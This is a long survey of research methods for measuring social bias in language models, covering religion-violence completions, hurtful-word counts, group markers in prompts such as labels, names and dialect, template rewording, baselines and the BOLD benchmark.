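| They go to the police to report an attack on their mosque | Violent ("attack") | Somebody else, against Muslims |
| They watch a film about a bomb disposal team | Violent ("bomb") | Nobody |
| They take a taxi home | Violent ("ax") | Nobody |

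The bank robbery is a false negative because neither "gun" nor "rob" is on the list. The vodka order, the film and the taxi are false positives.

False positives don't necessarily create a gap between groups, and can even narrow one. Suppose the rule wrongly flagged 10% of the non-violent completions about every group and missed no violent ones. Measured rates of 66% and 15% would then correspond to true rates of about 62% and 6%. The true gap would be 57 percentage points, slightly larger than the measured gap of 51, because the group with fewer violent completions has more non-violent ones for the rule to flag by mistake.

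If false positives were more common for Muslims, they would exaggerate the gap, as they can with toxicity scores, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. If only 15% of the completions about Muslims were truly violent, the rule would have to flag 60% of the harmless ones to reach 66% overall.

The way Abid and colleagues compiled the list is a more serious concern. They read 100 random GPT-3 completions and noted which words appeared in the violent ones. They don't say which groups those completions were about, but "axes", "throwing chairs" and "opened fire" all appear in the printed examples about Muslims. If the list was based mainly on completions about Muslims, it would be better at finding the kinds of violence GPT-3 attributed to Muslims than the kinds it attributed to other groups. For example, it could have missed any completions about Christians strangling or robbing people.

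### Violence by, against and near the named person

Even with an accurate list of violent words, the keyword rule can't identify who is responsible for the violence. A completion can depict Muslims as attackers, victims or bystanders. Stanford HAI warns that a biased model summarizing an article about Muslim victims of violence might wrongly call them the perpetrators. The keyword rule would probably count both that summary and an accurate one as violent.

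Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, used keywords to find violent completions from a newer version of GPT-3, then read them and removed the false positives. In 27% of the remaining completions, the person named in the prompt was not the perpetrator. In 16%, it was unclear whether the violence was a crime. Neither pattern was specific to one religion.

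These shares give a rough idea of how the original results might change. Removing 27% of the violent completions would lower the rate from 66% to 48% for Muslims and from 15% to 11% for Christians. If the unclear cases were a separate 16%, removing them too would lower the rates to 38% and 9%. The gap would shrink from 51 points to about 29, but the rate for Muslims would still be more than four times as high as the rate for Christians. These estimates assume that the original GPT-3 wrote about victims and bystanders as often as the newer version did, which nobody has checked.

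Some completions are hard even for a human reader to classify. One that Hemmatian and Varshney quote begins "A Muslim walked into a parish church with a bomb" and continues with the claim that this could never happen because Muslims are not allowed into churches. In another, a man enters a mosque and shouts "Allahu Akbar", followed by a comment that this could be considered terrorism. A rule that counted only violence by the named person would miss the prejudice in this second completion, which presents an ordinary religious phrase as a threat although nobody commits a violent act.

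### Replications with InstructGPT

The newer version was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human ratings to follow instructions and produce less toxic text. Hemmatian and Varshney registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose the most striking analysis afterwards. They ran one experiment with "A Muslim walked into a" and another with the original "Two Muslims walked into a", along with matching prompts for Christians and Hindus. They then replaced the religious labels with made-up names typical of each religion, and finally with the names of male American celebrities known for non-violent work.

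The table shows the number of completions in which the named person committed a violent crime. The percentages are based on the assumption that Hemmatian and Varshney divided the prompts equally among the three religions.

| Prompt | Completions per religion | Muslim | Christian | Hindu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion named | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Common names | 160 | 18 (11.3%) | 8 (5.0%) | 4 (2.5%) |
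| Celebrity names | 160 | 9 (5.6%) | 1 (0.6%) | 4 (2.5%) |

When the prompt named the religion, Hemmatian and Varshney estimated that about 3% of completions for Muslims were violent (confidence interval 1% to 5%). This is far below the earlier 66%, and the stricter definition of violence can explain at most part of the drop. They warn that with so few violent completions overall, a gap between groups is hard to detect (a floor effect).

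InstructGPT's completions still differed by religion. A separate classifier could usually identify the religion in the prompt from the completion alone, with an F1 score of 0.85 to 0.87 (F1 measures accuracy, and 1 is perfect). When the prompts used common names and never mentioned religion, the score was still 0.79 to 0.85.

Common names increased the rate of violent completions for all three groups, and the gap between Muslims and Christians grew from 2.5 percentage points to about 6. Hemmatian and Varshney suggest that OpenAI's training mainly weakened the link between violence and religious labels, so a Muslim-sounding name could still trigger the stereotype.

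Another possible explanation is that a full name makes the prompt resemble a different type of text. "A Christian walked into a" sounds like a joke, while a stranger's full name followed by "walked into a" sounds like a crime report. This would help explain why violent completions also appeared for Christian and Hindu names, though not why they were more common for Muslim ones. Testing the same names on the original GPT-3 would help separate the two explanations. Names can also indicate more than religion, such as nationality.

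The lower rate for celebrities suggests that a model relies less on a stereotype when it has information about the individual. InstructGPT sometimes used that information, as when it described a Muslim journalist visiting a newspaper office and introducing himself. But in another completion it correctly mentioned a different journalist's job and still described him carrying a bomb into a hospital. The evidence for a general effect is limited because the counts are small and the rate did not fall for Hindu names.

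The type of violence also differed between religions. Across all six experiments, 13 of the 32 violent completions about Muslims involved terrorism and 8 involved bombs. None of the 17 about Christians or Hindus involved either. Armed robbery was about equally common for all three groups, with 4 cases for Muslims, 3 for Christians and 3 for Hindus. A violent-completion rate does not show this difference, because a robbery and a bombing count the same.

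Another common theme was people turning themselves in to the police, which appeared in 11 of the completions about Muslims, 4 about Christians and 4 about Hindus. The prompt probably made this more likely, because a police station is a natural place for someone in a crime report to walk into.

### Results for ChatGPT in 2023

In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) expanded the work on InstructGPT to 1,200 completions of prompts that named a religion and 960 of prompts with common names. They also tested ChatGPT. This time they let the completions run to the maximum length, which gives a model more space to write something violent, so the study's rates are not directly comparable with those from shorter completions.

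The researchers used a longer list of keywords than Abid and colleagues, then read the flagged completions to see whether the named people had committed a crime. Their agreement was fairly good, with an average kappa of 0.72. When they disagreed, they counted the completion in a violent category if either of them had put it there. Reading only the flagged completions removes false positives, but it can't find violent completions that the keywords missed.

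InstructGPT again produced more violent completions after common names than after religious labels. Hemmatian and colleagues describe a gap in ChatGPT about as strong as the one in the original GPT-3, though they chart the rates without giving exact percentages. ChatGPT's gap was especially large when the prompt used a religious label, unlike the earlier pattern, in which common names brought out the difference.

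When prompts named a religion, Christians were the only group for which ChatGPT had a low rate of violent completions. The gap between Muslims and Hindus must therefore have been smaller than the gap between Muslims and Christians. When the prompts used common names instead, the Christian rate was no longer low. Part of the difference between Muslims and Christians in the religion prompts came from the unusually low Christian rate, so comparing only those two groups might wrongly suggest that ChatGPT singled out Muslims.

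Hemmatian and colleagues conclude that any benefit from InstructGPT's training had disappeared by the time of ChatGPT. The results show that a newer model can have a larger gap than an older one, but the two models differed in too many ways to tell why. ChatGPT, for example, was built for conversation and may have treated the prompt as a request for a longer, more dramatic story.

### Counting hurtful words with HONEST

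A completion can demean a group without describing violence. In *HONEST*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021) measured this by counting completions that contain a word from HurtLex, a list of hurtful words in many languages. They combined 15 templates, such as "The ___ dreams of being a", with 14 male and 14 female terms, such as "boys" and "woman", to make 420 prompts in each of six languages.

The HONEST score is the share of completions that contain a hurtful word:

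HONEST = number of completions with a HurtLex word / (number of prompts × completions per prompt)

The denominator is 8,400 completions, 20 for each of 420 prompts. If 1,092 completions contained a hurtful word, the score would be 13%, which is GPT-2's score in English.

The overall score doesn't show gaps, so Nozza and colleagues also compared categories of hurtful words by gender. They tested GPT-2 models and BERT-type models, which fill a blank with a single word. Words about prostitution made up about 9% of completions for women and 1.4% for men. Words about homosexuality made up about 4% for men and 1.2% for women.

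HurtLex has some of the same problems as the violence list. "He is gay" counts as hurtful, although it needn't be an insult. Nozza and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that sexual orientation shouldn't be among a model's first completions of a general prompt.

The list also covers the genders unequally. In Italian, HurtLex includes the masculine words for "clown" and "moron" but not the feminine ones, so a model could use the same insult for a man and a woman, and only the completion about the man would count. Across the languages, general insults appeared in 12.3% of completions about men and 9.2% of those about women, a difference Nozza and colleagues attribute to the word list. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) also notes that HONEST can miss hurtful expressions because of gaps in the list.

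Completion length also affects the score. Five English BERT-type models scored between 3% and 6%, while GPT-2 scored 13%. GPT-2 can write several words where a BERT-type model writes one, so it has more chances to produce a word on the list. Length would affect violent-completion rates in the same way, so researchers should compare groups using completions of similar length.

The two measures can disagree about the same text. A report that two men opened fire in a shop counts as violent even if it contains no hurtful words. An insult about a woman's sex life counts as hurtful, though it isn't violent. HONEST also tested gender rather than religion, so its results cannot be used to check the 66% figure.

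### Religion tests on newer models

Newer models have had little testing of this kind. *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied* (Carty, Fulda and Reade, 2026) reviewed more than 12,000 papers on bias in language models and found that researchers had paid much less attention to religion than to other characteristics. Recent studies that cover religion or terrorism tend not to measure violent completions.

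In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) had four chat models write debates between a "modern" expert and a "stereotyped" one. The models chose a group for each role from a list of five: Western, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans. In English debates about terrorism, GPT-4o gave Arabs the stereotyped role 89.3% of the time, LLaMA-3 96.7%, DeepSeek 99.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 99.5%.

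These figures are not comparable with Abid's 66%. The groups are ethnic and regional rather than religious, and many Arabs are not Muslim. The prompt also told the model to act as an analyst of cultural bias and required it to name a "stereotyped group". Naming Arabs could therefore reflect the model's own association of Arabs with terrorism, or it could be a report of a stereotype that other people hold. Saeed and colleagues argue that the models went beyond recognizing a stereotype by writing detailed, culturally specific arguments for it, but the prompt also asked for those arguments. They acknowledge that neutral labels, such as "Expert A" and "Expert B", would give a better test.

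Forced choice also exaggerates small preferences. If a model associates the role only slightly more strongly with Arabs than with Africans, it could still choose Arabs nearly every time. The 99.5% figure shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose very consistently, but it doesn't measure the strength of the association. Saeed and colleagues compare the results with the 20% each group would get if the models chose at random. But in the English terrorism debates, South Asians got 0.0% in both roles for all four models. The models or the classifiers may have treated "Indians" as including South Asians, in which case 20% is the wrong baseline.

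*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) adapted the work on Muslims and violence to loan decisions by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI chat model. When applications stated the applicant's religion, the model slightly favoured Muslims over Jewish and Buddhist applicants, by 5.7 and 4.2 percentage points. The model's explanations mentioned religion only about 3% of the time. The paper suggests that the result may differ from earlier findings because of the task or because of training for fairness in financial decisions.

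In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for thoughts on converting from one religion to another, using all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religions. Another language model rated how encouraging each answer was. On average, the models were more supportive of people joining Catholicism, Sikhism or the Bahá'í faith than of people leaving them. The reverse was true for atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses.

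Israelsen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, since some religions are less open to converts than others. The study shows that recent models still respond differently to different religions, but it can't show whether they associate any religion with violence.

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a test that would measure more directly whether models associate religious identities with violence. It has 1,200 base prompts, each in a Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular version. Some ask for a continuation, as in the original experiment, and others ask for a short biography or a summary of a neutral news event. A classifier marks whether the answer associates the named identity with violence, threat or criminality, and people check a sample of its labels. The test doesn't rely on a single prompt, and the classifier should be less likely than a keyword list to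 flag harmless phrases such as "shots of vodka".

The design also covers uses that tests of short completions omit. Models answer some prompts directly and others after reasoning step by step. In another set of prompts, they make or support decisions about loans, job applicants, asylum claims and flagged posts. The researchers add either recent news about conflict or neutral news to some prompts to see whether this context changes the gap.

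The June 2026 paper contains no usable results. Its main table labels the numbers "illustrative placeholders", and its limitations section calls the numerical results placeholders for a later version. The abstract and the body also give different figures for the same comparisons. The abstract still presents the figures as findings, and the workshop slides for *MIRAGE* repeat them, so other papers may cite them as real measurements.

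The measure for decisions needs a correction for chance differences before anyone runs the test. Mohammad and Sheikh average the absolute difference between the scores for the Muslim version and its match over all pairs, and treat any result above zero as a sign of unequal treatment. But they deliberately chose borderline cases, where a model's decision may vary from run to run. Suppose a model approves a borderline loan half the time whatever the applicant's religion, and the researchers average five decisions for each version. The two approval rates would still differ by an average of about 25 percentage points by chance. They also plan to report the signed difference, which would average out to zero for such a model.

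## Group labels, personal names and dialect in prompts

The first premise behind a claim of bias is that the prompts differ only in the group. Even in counterfactual prompts, the words that mark the group can also change how formal the prompt sounds, what it seems to be about, or how rich the person in it seems. Researchers mainly mark a group with a label ("a Black man"), a name that is much more common in one group than in others ("Tyrone"), or a dialect.

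Most of the tests described so far indicate the group of the person the text is about. Many newer tests indicate the user's group instead, by adding a label or name to a question or writing the question in dialect. The two kinds of test can give different results, since a model could describe Black people favourably and still give Black users worse advice.

### What else each marker changes

Group labels change the fewest words in a prompt. "The Black man worked as" and "The White man worked as" differ by only one word. But writers often don't mention a person's race when it is the majority one, so text that contains "the White man" is more likely than most to be about race. A label can therefore signal that identity is the topic.

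Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested a similar effect for gender. They gave six open models prompts about physical features, such as a moustache or long hair, and compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". In one pair of prompts, they changed "The word that immediately comes to mind" to "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind". Mentioning gender, or phrasing the prompt as a task with instructions, made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. In most of the models, these changes moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another. Some of this is unsurprising, because asking for a gendered pronoun differs from asking for a word. Still, a prompt that mentions gender may not show how a model behaves when gender isn't mentioned.

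A name fits more naturally into a sentence than a group label does, but it also suggests a person's age, social class and nationality. The names in these tests are rarely typical of the group because researchers choose distinctive ones. A name that Black and White Americans share would not indicate race. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* used the 40 names per group that a text-comparison model linked most clearly to that group and no other. Results from such names may not apply to a Black man called Michael. Names can also change what kind of text a prompt resembles, as may have happened in the InstructGPT tests of violent completions.

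Using dialect changes more of the prompt than using a group label or a personal name. Rewriting a sentence in African American English alters its grammar and spelling, and usually makes it less formal. If researchers use real posts instead of translations, the topics differ too. Dialect also doesn't match race exactly, since many Black Americans don't speak African American English and some people who aren't Black do.

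### The same questions with different markers

If all the markers measured how a model treats a group, they should give similar results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether someone such as an employer or landlord was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The models could answer only with yes, no or a number, so the study didn't need a scorer, which could have introduced errors.

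The researchers marked the user's race in four ways. They also asked each model to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The last column shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" when the marker was meant to signal a Black user.

| Marker | Example | Guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A note that the user is a Black male | 99.3% |
| Name | A note that the user's name is Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
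| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | A real exchange between a Black user and a chatbot | Below 2% |

When a test that uses names finds no gap, the reason may therefore be that the model didn't connect the names with a race. The model's guesses about race are an imperfect guide, though, because a cautious model might answer "unknown" even if the name had influenced it.

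Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each marker changed the answer to each question, compared with the same question without a marker, and then correlated these changes across markers. Three lists of Black names, with few names in common, gave almost identical results (a correlation of 0.99). Names and labels correlated at 0.84, but dialect correlated with the other markers at only 0.49.

The type of marker affected the model's answers more than the race it signalled. The changes were very similar for Black and White users marked in the same way (0.98), but less similar for Black users marked in different ways (0.66). Adding a note about the user seems to change a model's answers whoever the user is. Researchers can remove that shared change by comparing two groups with the same type of marker, but the remaining gap is small and depends on which type they use.

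Even the direction of the gap depended on the marker. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one marker favoured Black users while another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. A test with a single marker would have disagreed with the majority of markers 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender.

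Some markers had a million prompts per task, so even a tiny difference could count as a reversal. The majority isn't necessarily right, so the 32.4% measures disagreement rather than error. Still, the results show that different reasonable markers can give different measures of "the model's bias against Black users."

Dialect can change a model's answers without signalling race. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Its answers for those users were 4% and 8% higher on two tasks and 8% lower on the third. It may have been responding to informal wording, in which case White users who write informally could see similar changes. The gap affects people who write in African American English either way, but calling it a response to race would misdescribe its cause.

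*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six markers in seven models and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the markers. It correlated the models' answers, not the changes from an unmarked prompt. Models answer "yes" to a question about a serious symptom with almost any marker, so differences between questions can produce a high correlation even if the markers lead to different group disparities.

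The group gaps varied with the identity marker used. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations, each pairing a task with age, gender or race. Labels in the user's own message produced a significant gap in 20 of the combinations, real conversation histories in nine, and names in the system prompt, where a developer puts background instructions, in only one. They suggest that a model may take a user's stated identity as a request to tailor the answer. If so, a test that relies on such labels could overstate the gaps for users who never state their identity.

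### "Dialect vs Demographics"

*Dialect vs Demographics* applied the regard classifier to this question. It compared labels with dialect in two open chat models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. Both had to complete 2,219 sentence openings from BOLD, the Wikipedia set, about gender, race, religion and politics. Only the instruction before each opening changed:

| Version | Instruction |
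|---|---|
| Label | "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this", then a request for one sentence (also with "White" and "Singaporean") |
| African American English | "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", then a request for a "quick lil'" sentence |
| Singapore English | "Eh, I need help with this leh", then a similar request |
| Control | "Write a short one-sentence response to this prompt" |

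Some Wikipedia sentences are negative to begin with, so the study measured negative regard relative to the original text:

relative negative regard = negative regard of the model's sentence − negative regard of Wikipedia's sentence

A positive result means that the model's sentence makes its subject look worse than Wikipedia's does. The subject is the topic of the Wikipedia article, not the user, so the measure shows whether a user's identity changes how harshly the model writes about other people and ideas.

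The differences between groups were very small. With labels, relative negative regard was 0.005 lower for Black users and 0.008 lower for Singaporean users than for White users. With dialect, it was 0.006 higher for African American English and 0.016 higher for Singapore English than for the control. An average difference of 0.006 would result if 6 sentences in 1,000 went from no negative regard to the maximum. The topic mattered more. With labels, relative negative regard was 0.066 lower for politics than for gender.

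The study also reports that dialect worked as a "jailbreak", meaning it got past the model's safety training. Qwen never refused, so this finding comes from Gemma alone. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were refusals on safety grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is understandable because the prompts were unfinished sentences. Gemma evaded 630 of the prompts with the label "Black", or about 28%, but only 116 of those in African American English.

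Gemma evaded less often whenever the user left out the biography, whether or not the instruction was in dialect. The control instruction led to just 95 evasions, so that drop doesn't show that dialect bypasses safeguards. Only Singapore English, with 16, led to clearly fewer evasions than the control. The comparison between labels is much stronger evidence, because the prompts differ in one word. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse or evade when that word was "Black" than when it was "White".

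The dialect prompts are also a poor approximation of how people write. The researchers drafted them with a language model and checked them against linguistic guides, but no native speakers wrote them. Each dialect had only one instruction, so the results can't separate the effect of "Yo" from the effect of African American English.

### Dialect prejudice since 2024

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to dialect with *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same speaker use two dialects and judge each voice. One pair of tweets begins "I be so happy when I wake up" in one dialect and "I am so happy when I wake up" in the other. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives like "intelligent"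 and "lazy".

The study covered 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with African American English included "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". When the prompt named African Americans instead, the adjectives were much more favourable, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the strongest were all positive. Training on human feedback appeared to improve the models' associations with a named race but not with the dialect, so a test that used only group labels would have missed the negative associations with the dialect.

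Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a defendant's tweet, they returned a conviction 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they returned a death sentence rather than life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court would decide a case this way, so these figures are better evidence of an association between dialect and harsher outcomes in the models' output than of what would happen in a real trial.

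Hofmann and colleagues also considered whether the models responded negatively to any non-standard text. They repeated the test with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could account for the results.

Later studies have found the same prejudice in newer models. In early 2026, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 were less likely to call someone hireable when a text was in African American English, by 30.5 percentage points on average, but slightly more likely when a text contained a Black name, by 3.1 points. The two tests used different texts, and the dialect test used only 15 pairs. Even so, an employer who tested a model only with names could conclude that it slightly favours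 Black applicants.

It is less clear whether naming a dialect reduces the prejudice. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between dialects were generally larger when a model rated both tweets together. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in increased the gaps for two of the three when they rated tweets together, but reduced them for two of the three when they rated tweets separately. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that naming a German dialect such as Bavarian produced more bias than showing text written in it.

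Both studies present this as contrary to the 2024 results, but they named a dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group. Developers may have trained models to avoid negative statements about Black people without doing the same for "people who write in dialect". If so, all three results could be correct.

### Rewording a template

The rest of the prompt can affect measured bias as much as the group marker. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier bias tests by hand, for example by changing the tense or using a synonym. They compared the measured bias of one small model, RoBERTa, before and after the changes.

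One study reworded seven of the templates that Kiritchenko and Mohammad had written to test sentiment systems for gender bias. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 led to a different conclusion about bias than the original wording. Only one of these reversed the direction of the bias. The other 12 changed whether the gap was statistically significant, which can happen with a small change in the size of the gap.

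The largest changes came from a test in which the model fills in a blank. The template was "[person] is [trait]", where [person] was a word such as "he" or "she". The table shows the share of traits that RoBERTa linked more strongly with men.

| Wording | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "[person] is [trait]" | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "[person] was [trait]" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "[person] can be described as [trait]" | 6.1% | 2.7% |

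The model seems to link most traits with women when the wording uses "is" and with men when it uses "was". The average for positive traits over the three wordings is 31%, which describes none of them well. Testing more traits would make each row more precise, but it wouldn't help predict the result for a fourth wording. The average would apply to other wordings only if these three were a fair sample of how people write, and researchers normally make templates up rather than sampling them.

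The share for positive traits minus the share for negative ones is a more stable measure of whether the model associates better traits with men or with women. It is 0.6, −4.4 and 3.4 percentage points. The wording moved both columns together, so the subtraction cancels most of its effect. This doesn't always happen, but it is a reason to compare groups on the same wording and look at the differences before averaging.

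Some rewordings of a prompt also change the situation it describes. "The Muslim man had a job as" means much the same as "The Muslim man worked as", so a different gap between groups would suggest that the measure is unstable. "In prison, the Muslim man worked as" describes a new setting, and a different gap there could be a real feature of the model. Averaging over all three prompts would mix the two kinds of variation.

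Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, showed that rewording can also change which model looks less biased. In an example sentence from one benchmark, an engineer tells a client that "he" will need to pay on time, and the model decides whom "he" refers to. The bias score is the share of sentences where the answer changes if "he" becomes "she". The researchers added irrelevant details, such as that the client had just returned from the beach. On the original sentences, the model SpanBERT looked less biased than the small version of another model, UnifiedQA, but it looked more biased when a clause like this followed the mention of the client.

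In the second benchmark, a model has to recognize that "The doctor bought a bagel" doesn't establish whether a man bought it. Changing "bought" to "did not buy" lowered one model's score from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank relative to another model. Selvam and colleagues call this a reduction in bias but define the score so that higher means less bias, so the size of the change is clear but it is unclear whether bias rose or fell. Part of the score probably reflected how well the model handled negation, which has nothing to do with gender.

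Both rewording studies tested older, smaller models on classification or fill-in tasks, so the size of the effects they found may not carry over to chat models' completions. Some biases are also more consistent than the ones in those studies. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) had six recent models rate the people of 2,000 places on five qualities, including intelligence and morality. All six models gave lower ratings to the people of poorer places on every quality, and a check found little sign that the models had been tuned to the template.

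### Why unnatural prompts can still be useful

Templates can show that a word affects a model's output even if no one would ever type the prompt. If two prompts differ in one word and their completions differ by more than chance would explain, that word caused the difference. This is harder to establish with more natural prompts. Tweets by Black and White users, for example, differ in topic as well as dialect, so a gap between their completions could come from either.

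Hofmann and colleagues used two sets of tweets, one with the same meanings in both dialects and one with unrelated tweets in each. The matched set isolates the effect of dialect, while the unrelated set is closer to what a company would see if it screened applicants' posts. The results were similar overall, so the effect was not just a product of unnatural translations.

A template isolates the effect of a word only in a particular sentence. The effect of "Black" includes the effect of anything else the word implies, such as that race is the topic. If men fare worse in one wording and women in another, both effects are real, but neither shows that the model's output is generally worse for men or for women. Supporting that broader claim requires testing several markers and wordings and reporting the gap for each, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend for markers. For example, crossing three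 markers with ten wordings gives 30 gaps. If 28 of them point the same way, the evidence is much stronger than a thousand completions of a single prompt could provide. If only 16 do, the average gap could easily change direction with a different set of prompts.

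## What a group's score should be compared with

A gap between groups is evidence of bias only if the groups should have scored the same, even if the gap appears with every name, label and wording. Most tests assume they should, and compare the groups with each other. Researchers can also compare a model's text with what people write on the same subject, or compare how often the model writes something about a group with how often it is true of that group.

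### Three standards for the same result

In Abid and colleagues' test of GPT-3, 66% of completions about Muslims were violent, compared with roughly 15% of those about Christians. The interpretation of this result depends on which standard is used.

| Standard | Comparison | Result for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Muslims with Christians | A gap of about 51 percentage points |
| Human-written text | Completions with what people write after the same words | Unknown without a sample of such text |
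| Real-world frequency | Completions with what happens when people walk into places | Both rates are far too high |

Equal scores across groups are a common standard, partly because checking for them requires no outside data. There is also a moral case for equality, since a person's race or religion shouldn't by itself determine how a text portrays them. But a group's name affects which continuations are accurate. The prompt "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the" should be continued differently from the same prompt about Buddhism, and two accurate continuations can easily get different scores.

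A comparison with human-written text makes allowance for the subject. Suppose that 40% of a model's sentences about oncologists are negative and 5% of its sentences about florists are, while the figures for encyclopedia articles are 38% and 5%. The part of the gap that the subject doesn't explain is:

excess gap = (model's rate for A − human rate for A) − (model's rate for B − human rate for B)

This gives (40 − 38) − (5 − 5) = 2 percentage points, instead of 35. *Dialect vs Demographics* used a similar subtraction for regard. The weakness of this method is that a model that exactly reproduced the prejudice in human writing would have an excess gap of zero.

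Comparing a group's score with real-world frequencies avoids treating a prejudice as accurate because it is common in writing. It also reveals well-meant inaccuracies, such as stories in which half of all nurses are men. But real-world frequencies can themselves result from discrimination, and a statistic that is correct for a group may be wrong about the person in the text. Many scores also have no real-world counterpart. For example, there is no correct level of sentiment for a sentence about Islam.

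### How BOLD works

*BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021) allows comparisons between groups and with human text, because each of its 23,679 prompts is the start of a real Wikipedia sentence. Each prompt consists of the sentence's first five words plus the name, profession, religion or ideology it mentions.

| Attribute | Groups | Prompts | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 18 | 10,195 | Gender polarity |
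| Gender | 2 | 3,204 | Sentiment, toxicity, regard, emotion |
| Race | 4 | 7,657 | Sentiment, toxicity, regard (two groups only) |
| Religion | 7 | 639 | Sentiment, toxicity, emotion |
| Political ideology | 12 | 1,984 | Sentiment, toxicity, emotion |

Dhamala and colleagues used only prompts about actors for gender, so that differences between men's and women's jobs would not affect the results. Before scoring, they replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with "XYZ".

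They measured sentiment with VADER, using cut-offs of −0.5 and 0.5. For toxicity, they used a classifier with six labels, such as "threat" and "insult", and counted a text as toxic if the classifier gave it any of them. For regard, they used the classifier from Sheng's team, but only to compare men with women and Black with White Americans, since its training data didn't cover the other groups.

The emotion scores start from psychologists' ratings of single words for joy, anger, sadness, fear, disgust and three broader qualities, such as how pleasant a word is. Most words in a sentence are neutral, so an ordinary average would hide the emotional ones. Dhamala and colleagues gave more weight to words with strong scores:

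text score = sum of sgn(w) × w² / sum of |w|

Here w is a word's score, and sgn(w) is 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Two words that score 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.65 / 0.9 = 0.72, whereas their ordinary average is 0.45.

Gender polarity measures whether a text sounds as if it is about a man or a woman. Each word gets a score between −1 (used like "he") and 1 (used like "she"). One version of the measure combines these scores with the formula above, another uses the score of the most gendered word in the text, and a third counts words such as "his" and "woman".

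The first two versions had correlations above 0.9 with crowdworkers' labels, compared with only 0.58 for toxicity and 0.52 for sentiment. Crowdworkers agreed with just 46% of VADER's negative labels in this check.

### Where the models differed from Wikipedia

Dhamala and colleagues tested GPT-2, BERT and CTRL, whose style depends on a tag before the prompt. They counted CTRL as three models, one for each of the tags they used (Wikipedia, opinions and passing thoughts). They state in their abstract that most of the five models were more biased than Wikipedia's own text across all the attributes, but their detailed results are more mixed.

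For professions, only 6.57% of the texts sounded male or female. The table shows the number of male texts for each female one, classifying each text by its most gendered word.

| Professions | Wikipedia | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 1.43 | 0.86 | 2.16 |
| Science and technology | 6.60 | 2.90 | 7.68 |
| Industry and manufacturing | 0.80 | 0.83 | 2.26 |
| Health care and medicine | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

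In science and technology, BERT came much closer to equality than Wikipedia did, so it does well if the standard is equality and badly if the standard is matching Wikipedia. Averaged over the four rows, the ratio was 2.29 for Wikipedia and 3.18 for GPT-2, but three of the five models had lower ratios than Wikipedia. Human text doesn't necessarily match the world either, since Wikipedia's sentences about industry leaned slightly female, although men hold most manufacturing jobs in the United States.

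Negative sentiment appeared in 6.9% of the texts about male actors and 4.7% of those about female actors. Texts about men also expressed anger, sadness, fear and disgust more often. Yet positive regard was more common for men in Wikipedia's sentences and in the output of all five models. Only GPT-2 produced negative regard more often for women (33.0%) than for men (27.9%).

Among the racial groups, negative sentiment was most common for African Americans (8.2%), followed by European Americans (7.5%), Hispanic Americans (7.0%) and Asian Americans (4.9%). Toxicity was also highest for African Americans, but below 0.3% for every group.

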